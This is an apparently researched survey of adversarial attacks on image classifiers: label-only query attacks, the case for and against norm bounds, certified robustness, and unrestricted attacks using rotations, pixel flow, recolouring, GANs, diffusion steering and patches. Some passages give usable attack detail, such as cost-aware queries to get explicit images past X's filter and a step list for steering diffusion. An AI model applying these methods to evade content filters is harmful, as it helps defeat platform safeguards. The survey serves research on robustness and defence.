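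*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an L0 attack that starts from a misclassified image and restores groups of entries to their original values, keeping each restoration only if the image still fools the model. Large groups save queries early on, when many changes are unnecessary, but later they nearly always fail and smaller groups work better. RLGPA therefore trains a small network by reinforcement learning to choose the group size and the order of the tests, based on recent progress and the remaining queries. The network keeps learning from one image to the next. After 40 images, the median number of changed entries on a fixed set of test images had fallen from 165 to 23.

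In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, RLGPA succeeded 61% of the time while changing at most 1% of the entries (about 30), compared with 25% for SparseEvo, an earlier evolutionary attack. Against a ResNet-50, with changes limited to 0.5% of entries, RLGPA succeeded 75.5% of the time, compared with 29.0% for earlier work.

### How realistic is the setting?

Assuming that an attacker sees only labels understates what some services reveal. Clarifai, for example, returned scores for the classes it recognised, but Brendel and colleagues chose to ignore them. Where a service returns only a label, whether an attack is practical depends on how many queries it needs.

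Query prices and request limits alone no longer make these attacks impractical. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries take 11 hours. They cost $1,800 per attacked image at the price Guo and colleagues quoted the same year, $1.50 per 1,000 images. HopSkipJump's first 5,000 queries take under three minutes and cost $7.50. RayS averages 574 queries on ResNet-50, which cost less than a dollar. A service can still check for the long series of near-identical images that all these attacks produce.

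Rounding in image files hinders HopSkipJump, as it does ZOO. HopSkipJump sets the probe distance r to the current distance divided by the number of entries. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 entries at a distance of 10, r is about 0.00007. This is spread over all the entries, so each one changes by far less than one brightness level. An attacker could use larger probes, but the boundary's curvature would then distort the estimate more. Rounding affects RayS less because RayS flips whole blocks by several brightness levels.

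*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) uses a surrogate model to guide a label-only search when the attacker has very few queries. Park, Miller and McLaughlin report about five times the success rate of comparable attacks, especially with limits of 100 and 250 queries. The attacker again needs a suitable surrogate, which earlier label-only attacks did not require.

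Some queries also carry a penalty. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of someone trying to get explicit pictures past the social network X's filter. An account can post up to 2,400 times a day, but X suspends it after roughly 5 to 10 violations. The filter would flag about half of the queries in an ordinary decision-based attack, so an account would last about 20 posts.

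Debenedetti and colleagues had already designed "stealthy" attacks, which avoid flagged queries by approaching the boundary in tiny steps from the safe side. These attacks can make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. Salmani and colleagues calculate that the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and that, because of the daily limit, the unflagged ones would use up about 400.

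If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, their own method searches along a line by testing a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the safe end, instead of the midpoint. With c = 3, this is a quarter of the way, and only about one test in four gets flagged. With c = 1 the method is ordinary bisection, and as c grows it approaches the stealthy attacks' step-by-step search. At c = 1,000, ordinary bisection costs about 2.5 times as much as this method.

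The attack changes its estimate of the normal in a similar way. It moves the centre of its random probes away from the boundary into the safe region, so that fewer probes get flagged, and gives the flagged ones more weight in the average. The two changes can be added to HopSkipJump, GeoDA and CGBA, and in some settings they improve on existing attacks by up to 40%.

A saving of that size doesn't make the attack on X practical. HopSkipJump's first 1,000 queries would cause about 500 violations and use up at least 50 accounts. After that many queries on ImageNet, the median L2 distance was 9.8, more than three times the usual budget.

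## 2018: the case for and against the norm bound

By 2018, most research on adversarial images limited the attacker to a norm ball. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes Lp norms as the academic community's de facto standard. For images, these norms stand in for human perception, and a change with a small norm is supposed to guarantee that a person would still see the same thing. In 2018, several researchers tested this assumption and asked whether real attackers would keep to such a limit.

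### Why small changes should not matter

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the limited precision of digital images. A file with 256 brightness levels cannot record a change smaller than one level, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to such a change, even if it affects every pixel value. This leads naturally to the L∞ norm, which limits the change to each value separately.

Strictly, the argument applies only to changes smaller than one level. It roughly fits their ImageNet example, in which a perturbation of about one level made GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph. It does not justify the usual CIFAR-10 budget of eight levels, or the 0.25 they used on MNIST and defended on other grounds. Tanay and Griffin called the choice of L∞ reasonable but arbitrary, because people's impression of a change also depends on how many pixels it affects.

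A broader argument for the norm bound is that it lets researchers score attacks automatically, without asking anyone to label the altered images. If the norm ball is small enough, they can assume that every image inside it has the same class as the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

Some norms suit it better than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The table compares two of these pairs with a calculated example in which every pixel moves 0.3 towards grey, which fades the digit but leaves it readable.

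| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a 3 to a 7 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| From a 7 to a 9 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Every pixel 0.3 towards grey | 784 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

In L0, L1 and L2, the faded digit is further from the original than a digit of another class is. It is closer only in L∞. Goodfellow acknowledged that evenly spread noise is the worst case for the other norms, and that L0 and L1 can work better in other examples.

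### Claims that others can check

A norm and a budget also make a claim of robustness precise enough to refute. Athalye and colleagues offer as a model the claim of 90% accuracy within an L∞ distance of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. Anyone can test this by looking for adversarial examples within that distance. A claim to resist "changes that people would not notice" is much harder to test, because attacker and defender can disagree about every image. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a stated threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

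Norm balls are also mathematically convenient. The best step for a linear loss and the projection back into an L2 or L∞ ball both have formulas, which is why FGSM and PGD are simple.

Precedent was another major reason researchers used Lp norms. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for L0, L2 and L∞ because most earlier work had used one of the three. They wrote that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, declined to say which was best, and left the search for a better one to future research.

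### Proofs of robustness

With norm balls, researchers can also prove that no attack up to a certain size can succeed. Exact methods work only on fairly small networks, but randomised smoothing works on networks of any size. It builds a smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

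Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed this defence with a looser guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest L2 radius that the vote alone can guarantee. Suppose the most common class has probability at least p_A under the noise and every other class has at most p_B. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for any perturbation with an L2 norm below

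R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

No perturbation within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 can change this answer.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier that would produce the same vote. With two classes, this classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation, placed so that 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side. The boundary is therefore 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. Moving the image 0.3 towards it reduces the correct share of the vote to 75%, and moving it 0.64 produces a tie. For any other classifier with the same 90% vote, the same move leaves the correct share at least as high.

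The true probabilities are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet images, with the best σ for each radius.

| L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
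| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

At the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0, the guarantee covered only about one image in eight. Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote guarantees nothing outside this ball, because for every longer perturbation, some classifier with the same vote changes its answer. The L2 ball therefore comes from the symmetry of Gaussian noise, and the theorem holds whether or not the images inside it look similar to people.

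### A test that a robust model should pass

Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is very limited and does not match real threats well, but they defend it as a minimum test. A model that fails on small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, who usually has more freedom, though a model that passes the test may still fail against that attacker.

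This reasoning assumes that the attacker can set exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues found that some small perturbations disappear when the image passes through a printer and a camera, so a model could fail the norm-bounded test and still resist an attacker who has to use printed images.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, a group that included Goodfellow, Goodfellow and his 2014 co-authors meant the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions trained directly on the norm-bounded problem, and they did not seem to carry over. Gilmer and colleagues took the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept about 89% accuracy under strong attacks within its L∞ budget, and changed only background pixels, by any amount. Its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line at a random angle across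 a digit also fooled the network, after a median of six queries.

### Does a small norm mean a similar picture?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split the assumption about perception into two claims, that a small Lp distance between two images is necessary for them to look alike and that it is sufficient. They argued that both claims are false, since images can look alike when they are far apart and look different when they are close together.

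Slight rotations and shifts disprove the first claim. In two examples from earlier work, such a change left a small photograph of an animal looking much the same but altered at least 3,010 of its 3,072 entries. The L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual budget.

To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a network. A third group saw images with perturbations of about the same size, designed to mislead people as well. To make this third set, a member of the team edited digits by hand for L0, and a gradient attack lowered the images' similarity to the originals on SSIM, a measure of image quality, for L2 and L∞. The table shows how often participants chose the original label.

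| Dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0, about 4.5% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the most damaging because the hand-edited digits differed from the originals in about 35 pixels on average, compared with about 38 for images made by JSMA, a published attack, in the same study.

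The CIFAR-10 results are less informative about current practice because they use larger distances. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual budget, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times. The L2 distance is even larger than the 3.61 that Risse and colleagues measured between the closest two photographs of different classes.

Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower norm bound might make it impossible to fool people, but warn that it could also exclude adversarial examples that fool networks. This is hardly a problem for undefended networks, because the Carlini–Wagner attacks needed average perturbations well below the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. It matters more for robust networks, which take larger perturbations to fool.

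The study also shows only that misleading images exist within these limits, and ordinary attacks may rarely find them. In the L0 and L2 tests, adversarial examples designed to fool only the network did not significantly reduce people's accuracy.

### Who would attack this way?

Even a norm that matched human perception perfectly might not describe a real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues examined defence papers that claimed to improve security and found that well over fifty assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm ball. They then looked for real situations that would limit an attacker in this way or others.

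| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image, with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling case found |
| A given image, with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries the intended content | Spam images or malware |
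| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The norm-bounded attacker fits the first row best. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the change small. The user trying to get explicit pictures past X's filter is in a similar position.

Defence papers often mentioned altered stop signs that might fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could just knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Even without an attacker, a safe car has to cope with signs that are missing or have blown down.

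They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences make this easier because they reduce accuracy on unmodified images. For example, adversarial training reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network from 95.2% to 87.3%. An attacker submitting random test images would need about 21 attempts on average to find an error in the ordinary network, but about 8 in the adversarially trained one.

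Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point in the same paper. He argued that an attacker cares less about how many errors a model makes than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared with other models. FGSM finds errors reliably even though it tries only one point in each norm ball. Goodfellow thought the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. The robust network makes fewer errors overall if attacks make up more than about 16% of its inputs, according to Mądry and colleagues' figures for 20 steps of PGD. For another defence, adversarial logit pairing, the paper gives a threshold of 7.1%. Both figures assume that the attacker uses a particular norm-bounded attack.

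Gilmer and colleagues make clear that the objection applies only to research that claims to improve security. Carlini and colleagues give two other reasons to study small perturbations, neither of which depends on a realistic attacker. One is to measure how a system behaves in the worst case, and the other is to compare machines with people, who rarely make such errors. Goodfellow likewise defended the work as basic research that might later help security.

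### When the true class changes inside the ball

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual attack by looking for images within the norm bound whose true class changes while the model's answer stays the same. A model that never changes its answer inside the norm ball must get any such image wrong.

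The automated attack took an MNIST digit and, after trying small rotations and shifts, found the closest digit of another class in the training set. It then moved the original towards that digit within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| L∞ budget | Automated attack | Edited by hand |
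|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An L0 version succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing an average of 26 pixels.

Zhang and colleagues had trained a network that provably keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change up to 0.4. The network kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automated examples at this limit but agreed with people on only 63. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where people no longer saw the original digit.

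A budget of 0.4 lets an attacker dim an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one with a brightness of 0.4. People can see the new shape, but a network that treats every pixel above 0.5 as ink still detects exactly the old digit. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks can learn such rules because MNIST is so tidy. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps identify an 8 in this dataset, although it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general.

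Choosing a smaller budget is a possible reply, but distances between existing images do not establish which budget is safe, because an attacker can create images that the dataset lacks. The closest two MNIST digits of different classes are 0.88 apart, yet even the usual budget of 0.3 is sometimes too large.

For colour photographs, the known examples exceed the usual limits. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an L∞ change of 25/255, about three times the usual limit, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. They also cite an ImageNet example in which a change of 16/255, four times the usual limit, made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. They expect the problem to spread to photographs as networks become robust to larger changes.

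A smaller budget may not remove the problem completely. Even MNIST networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than undefended ones. But these digits lie outside the budgets the networks were trained for, so the results show a drawback of the training without refuting the claim made for it. The undefended network agreed with people on only 33% of the successful L∞ examples at 0.3, compared with 0% for a network trained with PGD at that budget. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

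### Could a better measure replace the norm?

Other simple measures of similarity have the same weaknesses. Sharif and colleagues examined SSIM, which gives identical pictures a score of 1. A slightly rotated and shifted picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original. A portrait of Judi Dench scored 0.87 with some noise added, but 0.95 with her face replaced by Daniel Craig's.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure of distance between images would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They required every image to be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

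The theorem rules out a measure that captures every harmless change, but testing robustness requires less. A researcher needs only a region around each image where the class stays the same, and the region may leave out many other images of that class. A small enough norm ball can meet this requirement, so the theorem does not rule out a conservative norm bound.

### One budget, many kinds of change

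Even a small enough budget doesn't determine how the attacker distributes the changes across the image. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied this for L1 attacks, which tend to make large changes to a few entries. They kept the L1 budget but capped the change to any one entry. With a budget of 4, an attacker without a cap can turn four entries fully on or off, while an attacker with a cap of 16/255 must change at least 64 entries to use the whole budget.

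The attack has to account for the cap while it searches. Suppose a step proposes changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the L1 budget is 0.5. The ordinary L1 projection subtracts the same amount, here 0.15, from each change and stops at zero, which leaves 0.35, 0.15 and 0. Capping these at 0.25 gives 0.25, 0.15 and 0, which leaves a fifth of the budget unused. Projecting onto both limits together subtracts only 0.075 before applying the cap and gives 0.25, 0.225 and 0.025, which uses the full budget.

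Against a CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations capped at 16/255, one attack succeeded on 92% of images when it applied the cap throughout the search and on 47% when it applied it only to the finished perturbation. For another attack, the rates were 92% and 4%.

Shirian and colleagues tested three attacks on six ordinary combinations of dataset and network. For each of the 18 settings, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success. This cap was never above 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, while the largest change to any entry fell by a median of 80%. The table shows four of the settings. APGD-L1 is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and SLIDE is an older L1 attack.

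| Dataset and network | Attack | Cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD-L1 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 56% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% |

The 97% is partly a result of the method, since Shirian and colleagues chose each cap to keep at least 95%. The tightness of the caps is more informative, because it shows that the attacks had been making large changes that were mostly unnecessary.

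In the last row, the cap increased the success rate. A stricter limit cannot create adversarial examples, so the uncapped attack must have missed some. An ordinary L1 test would have made this network look more robust than it was.

The cap lowered peaks even when perturbations had the same L1 norm. In Shirian and colleagues' comparison of such APGD-L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the median largest change was 0.063 with the cap and 0.306 without it.

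Results were less consistent on adversarially trained networks. On two networks trained for L∞, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested, perhaps because these networks had learned to resist small changes spread over the image, so the attack needed large changes to a few entries. SLIDE kept its success on the ImageNet network with a cap of 4/255, but even without a cap it fooled that network on only 6% of images.

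### Why 1, 2 and infinity?

Researchers also often choose p out of habit. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) note in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that papers usually set p to 1, 2 or infinity without investigating other values.

They tried values of p from 1 to 2 on nine networks and four datasets. Because values of ε aren't comparable across norms, they set the budget separately for each p so that every attack reduced accuracy to a third of its normal level. They then measured each perturbation's sparsity (how concentrated it was in a few entries) and smoothness (how little it changed under blurring and similar tests). Both properties may make a perturbation harder to notice.

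Perturbations generally became smoother and less sparse as p increased. The best compromise between smoothness and sparsity was usually a p between 1.3 and 1.5, close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and often higher for transformers. Eilers and colleagues conclude that p = 1 and p = 2 are generally poor choices when both properties matter.

Their scoring method makes this conclusion likely from the start. It rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1 and picks the value of p whose lowest score is highest. If smoothness is lowest at p = 1 and sparsity is lowest at p = 2, the lowest score at both ends is 0, so the method has to pick a value in between. The results at p = 1 also come from a different attack algorithm, which affected how sparse the perturbations were.

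A value such as 1.4 may still be useful to an attacker who wants perturbations that are both sparse and smooth. But the study doesn't show that it would make a better threat model than 1 or 2. Eilers and colleagues did not test L∞ or ask people which perturbations they noticed.

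## From 2018: attacks without a norm bound

An unrestricted attack may change an image by any amount, or create a new one, as long as people still see the true class. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the classifier labels differently from people. Norm-bounded adversarial examples are a special case if the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged.

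### Checking the true class

Without a small norm ball, researchers can't assume that an altered image keeps its label. The most direct check is to ask people. Song and colleagues showed each image to five online workers, who chose a class or "N/A", and took the majority answer as the true label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the official label 99.6% of the time. But an image can get a majority label even if two of the five workers saw something else, and a vote on the class doesn't test whether the image looks genuine.

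Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a stricter rule that requires at least three people to all be certain of the class. The rule removes doubtful images, but it also discards real classifier errors on images that one person finds unclear.

Automatic checks are cheaper. LPIPS, a learned measure of distance, compares how the layers of a neural network respond to two images. It needs an original, so it can't check an image made from scratch. Shirian and colleagues, who used it on their L1 attacks, caution that a lower LPIPS distance does not show that the change is invisible to people. A second classifier can check new images, but *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image can pass this check without looking realistic to people.

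### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) lets the attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. This attack has only three unknowns, so the attacker can try every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts (775 images) without using gradients. The table gives the accuracy of normally trained networks.

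| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On the two colour datasets, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random guess. The gradient attack gets stuck because the loss has many low local maxima as the angle and shifts vary. Under a norm bound, by contrast, PGD reaches similar losses from most starting points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most adversarial examples.

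Rotations and shifts cause errors even when they push no part of the object out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing was lost, and trained networks on the bordered images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. They did not ask people to label the transformed images, but a 30° tilt, though easy to see, seldom makes an animal or a vehicle hard to recognise.

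Training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under grid search to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised it to 69.2% and 52.8%, but took about six times as long as ordinary training. The best results, 82% and 56%, came from also classifying several randomly transformed copies of each image and taking the most common answer.

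### Moving pixels

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced stAdv, an attack that optimises a flow field with a separate horizontal displacement Δu and vertical displacement Δv for each pixel of the new image. Each pixel takes its value from the displaced point in the original. If that point falls between pixels, the attack averages the nearest four, giving closer ones more weight.

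If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and its right-hand neighbour 0.4, a displacement of a quarter of a pixel to the right changes the first pixel's brightness to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. In an area of even brightness, the same displacement changes nothing. The attack therefore has the most effect at edges, where Xiao and colleagues usually found the largest displacements.

The attack solves

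minimise margin(x′, t) + τ · Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²) over all displacements

where x′ is the new image, margin is the Carlini–Wagner logit margin for the target class t, and the sum covers all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q. The second term penalises neighbours that move differently, so the picture bends smoothly. It does not limit the displacement itself, and shifting the whole picture costs nothing.

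On normally trained networks, stAdv reached its target class in at least 99.95% of attempts on MNIST and 98.8% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people ImageNet-style pictures beside their adversarial versions for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic, but did not ask them to label the pictures. Participants chose the adversarial version 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

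Averaging each pixel with its neighbours restored the correct label for only about half of the CIFAR-10 images. When the attack took the averaging into account, it again succeeded almost every time.

### Colour and texture

Song and colleagues mention a simple colour attack that converts the image to hue, saturation and brightness, then shifts the hue and saturation. A car recoloured from red to blue is still a car, but the new image can be very far from the original in any norm. Turning a pixel from pure red to pure blue changes two of its three RGB values by 1. Doing this to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image gives an L2 distance of √2,048 ≈ 45, about 90 times the usual budget.

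ReColorAdv (2019) optimises a function that maps each colour to a new one and applies it to the whole image, so pixels that had the same colour still match afterwards. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports that the attack reduced the accuracy of normally trained networks to 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe several related attacks. One alters texture and colour, another exaggerates fine detail, and a third adds motion blur. A fourth uses knowledge of how people perceive colour to choose which parts of a picture to recolour. This choice sometimes matters because colour can help define the class. For example, an orange recoloured yellow may look like a lemon.

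### New images from a generator

Song and colleagues generated images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator g turns a list of random numbers z and a class y into an image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. They also trained an auxiliary classifier c to check that the image shows class y.

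The attacker picks a random starting list z⁰ and then changes z to minimise

−ln f(t | g(z, y)) + (λ₁/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · ln c(y | g(z, y))

Here f(t | ·) is the target model's probability for the wrong class t, m is the number of entries in z, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first term pushes the target model towards predicting t, and the last keeps the auxiliary classifier predicting y. The middle term lets each entry of z move freely by up to ε and penalises any movement beyond that. This makes different starting points produce different images, but does not keep the result close to any real photograph.

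The next table gives success rates against adversarially trained networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains faces, which the network classified by gender. A generated image counts as a success if the network predicts the target class and most of the workers see the class it was meant to show.

| Dataset | PGD | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
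| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because PGD had to stay within a norm bound but could aim for any wrong class.

Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST networks whose error rates had been proven not to exceed 35.0% and 5.8%, respectively, under any L∞ change of up to 0.1. For each network, they generated 1,000 images of each digit, all of which the network misclassified. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of the images, respectively. This does not contradict the proofs, which cover only images close to a given set of real ones.

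The remaining 11% to 13% were the generator's mistakes. For the digit 1, people rejected about half of the images. The search finds images on which the generator and the classifier disagree, and either one can be wrong, so the success rate means little without human labels.

People could also usually tell the generated digits from real ones. When they saw the two side by side, they identified the fake 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 88% to 93% for PGD images distorted enough to reach a similar attack success rate.

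Newer generators produce much more realistic pictures. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) searches the input space of StyleGAN2, which makes detailed pictures of subjects such as faces and vehicles. The paper's attack, Latent-HSJA, adapts HopSkipJump to this space.

### Steering a diffusion model

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists diffusion models alongside GANs and autoencoders as tools for making adversarial examples. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it over many steps.

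At each step, the current image is a known mixture of picture and noise:

current image = a · picture + b · noise

The model predicts the noise, and this prediction also gives an estimate of the finished picture. If a is 0.8, b is 0.6, a pixel's current value is 0.7 and the predicted noise is 0.5, the estimate for that pixel is (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5.

An attacker can use this estimate to steer the process:

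1. Estimate the finished picture and run the target classifier on it.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the current noisy image.
3. Remove some noise as usual, and also move the image slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label.
4. Repeat until no noise is left.

The estimate matters because a classifier trained on clean photographs gives unreliable gradients on very noisy ones. After each push, the model's next denoising step tends to move the image back towards a natural-looking one. Pushing too hard can leave visible artefacts or change what the picture shows, so this method also needs a check that the true class hasn't changed.

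The attacker can alter an existing photograph by adding noise to it and steering the diffusion model as it removes the noise. Adding a little noise preserves the layout and changes only details, while adding more allows larger changes but may produce an image that no longer resembles the original. The attacker can intervene at every denoising step, whereas a GAN attack searches for one good input to the generator.

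### Patches and physical objects

A patch attack can set the pixels in a small region to any values and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image. It contains 7,500 colour values, each of which can change by up to 1, so the L2 norm of the change can reach about 87. The usual ImageNet budget is 3.0.

To make a patch that works on many images, the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation, pasting the patch onto different pictures at random positions, sizes and angles. The attacker can then print the patch and put it on or next to an object.

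Guo and colleagues' survey also describes textures for three-dimensional objects and eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. All of these must work under different lighting and from different angles, and use colours that the printer can reproduce. People can see the patch or the glasses, but they can still recognise the object or the wearer as long as the addition doesn't cover too much. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore class patches as unrestricted attacks but not as imperceptible ones.

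### Bird or bicycle?

In September 2018, Brown and colleagues announced a contest that would allow attackers to use any of these methods. Defenders had to build a model that could tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could photograph birds, edit or render pictures, or generate new ones (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*).

The judges would accept an image only if they all agreed that it showed a real bird or a real bicycle, but not both. The object had to be complete, unobstructed and at least half the size of the image. The model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It had to correctly label at least 80% of a set of clean images and could abstain on every adversarial one, but a single confident mistake would break it. Half the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days, and the other half was for attackers who broke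 defences.

Before the main contest, a warm-up tested defences against three fixed attacks. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists accuracies when the model abstains on a fifth of the images.

| Model | Rotation and shift grid | SPSA (L∞) | Boundary Attack (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
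| LLR adversarial training, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Brown and colleagues had warned that passing the warm-up would prove little. They wrote a defence in a few lines of code that stopped both norm-bounded attacks by adding noise to the image and returning only 0 or 1 for each class. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary that the Boundary Attack follows, and SPSA cannot measure a slope from the rounded output. The defence does not help against the attack that tries every rotation and shift in a grid.

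The contest itself seems never to have started. In April 2020, the organisers were checking the December 2019 entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a status note in a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, still gives September 2020 as the date of the last change to the code.

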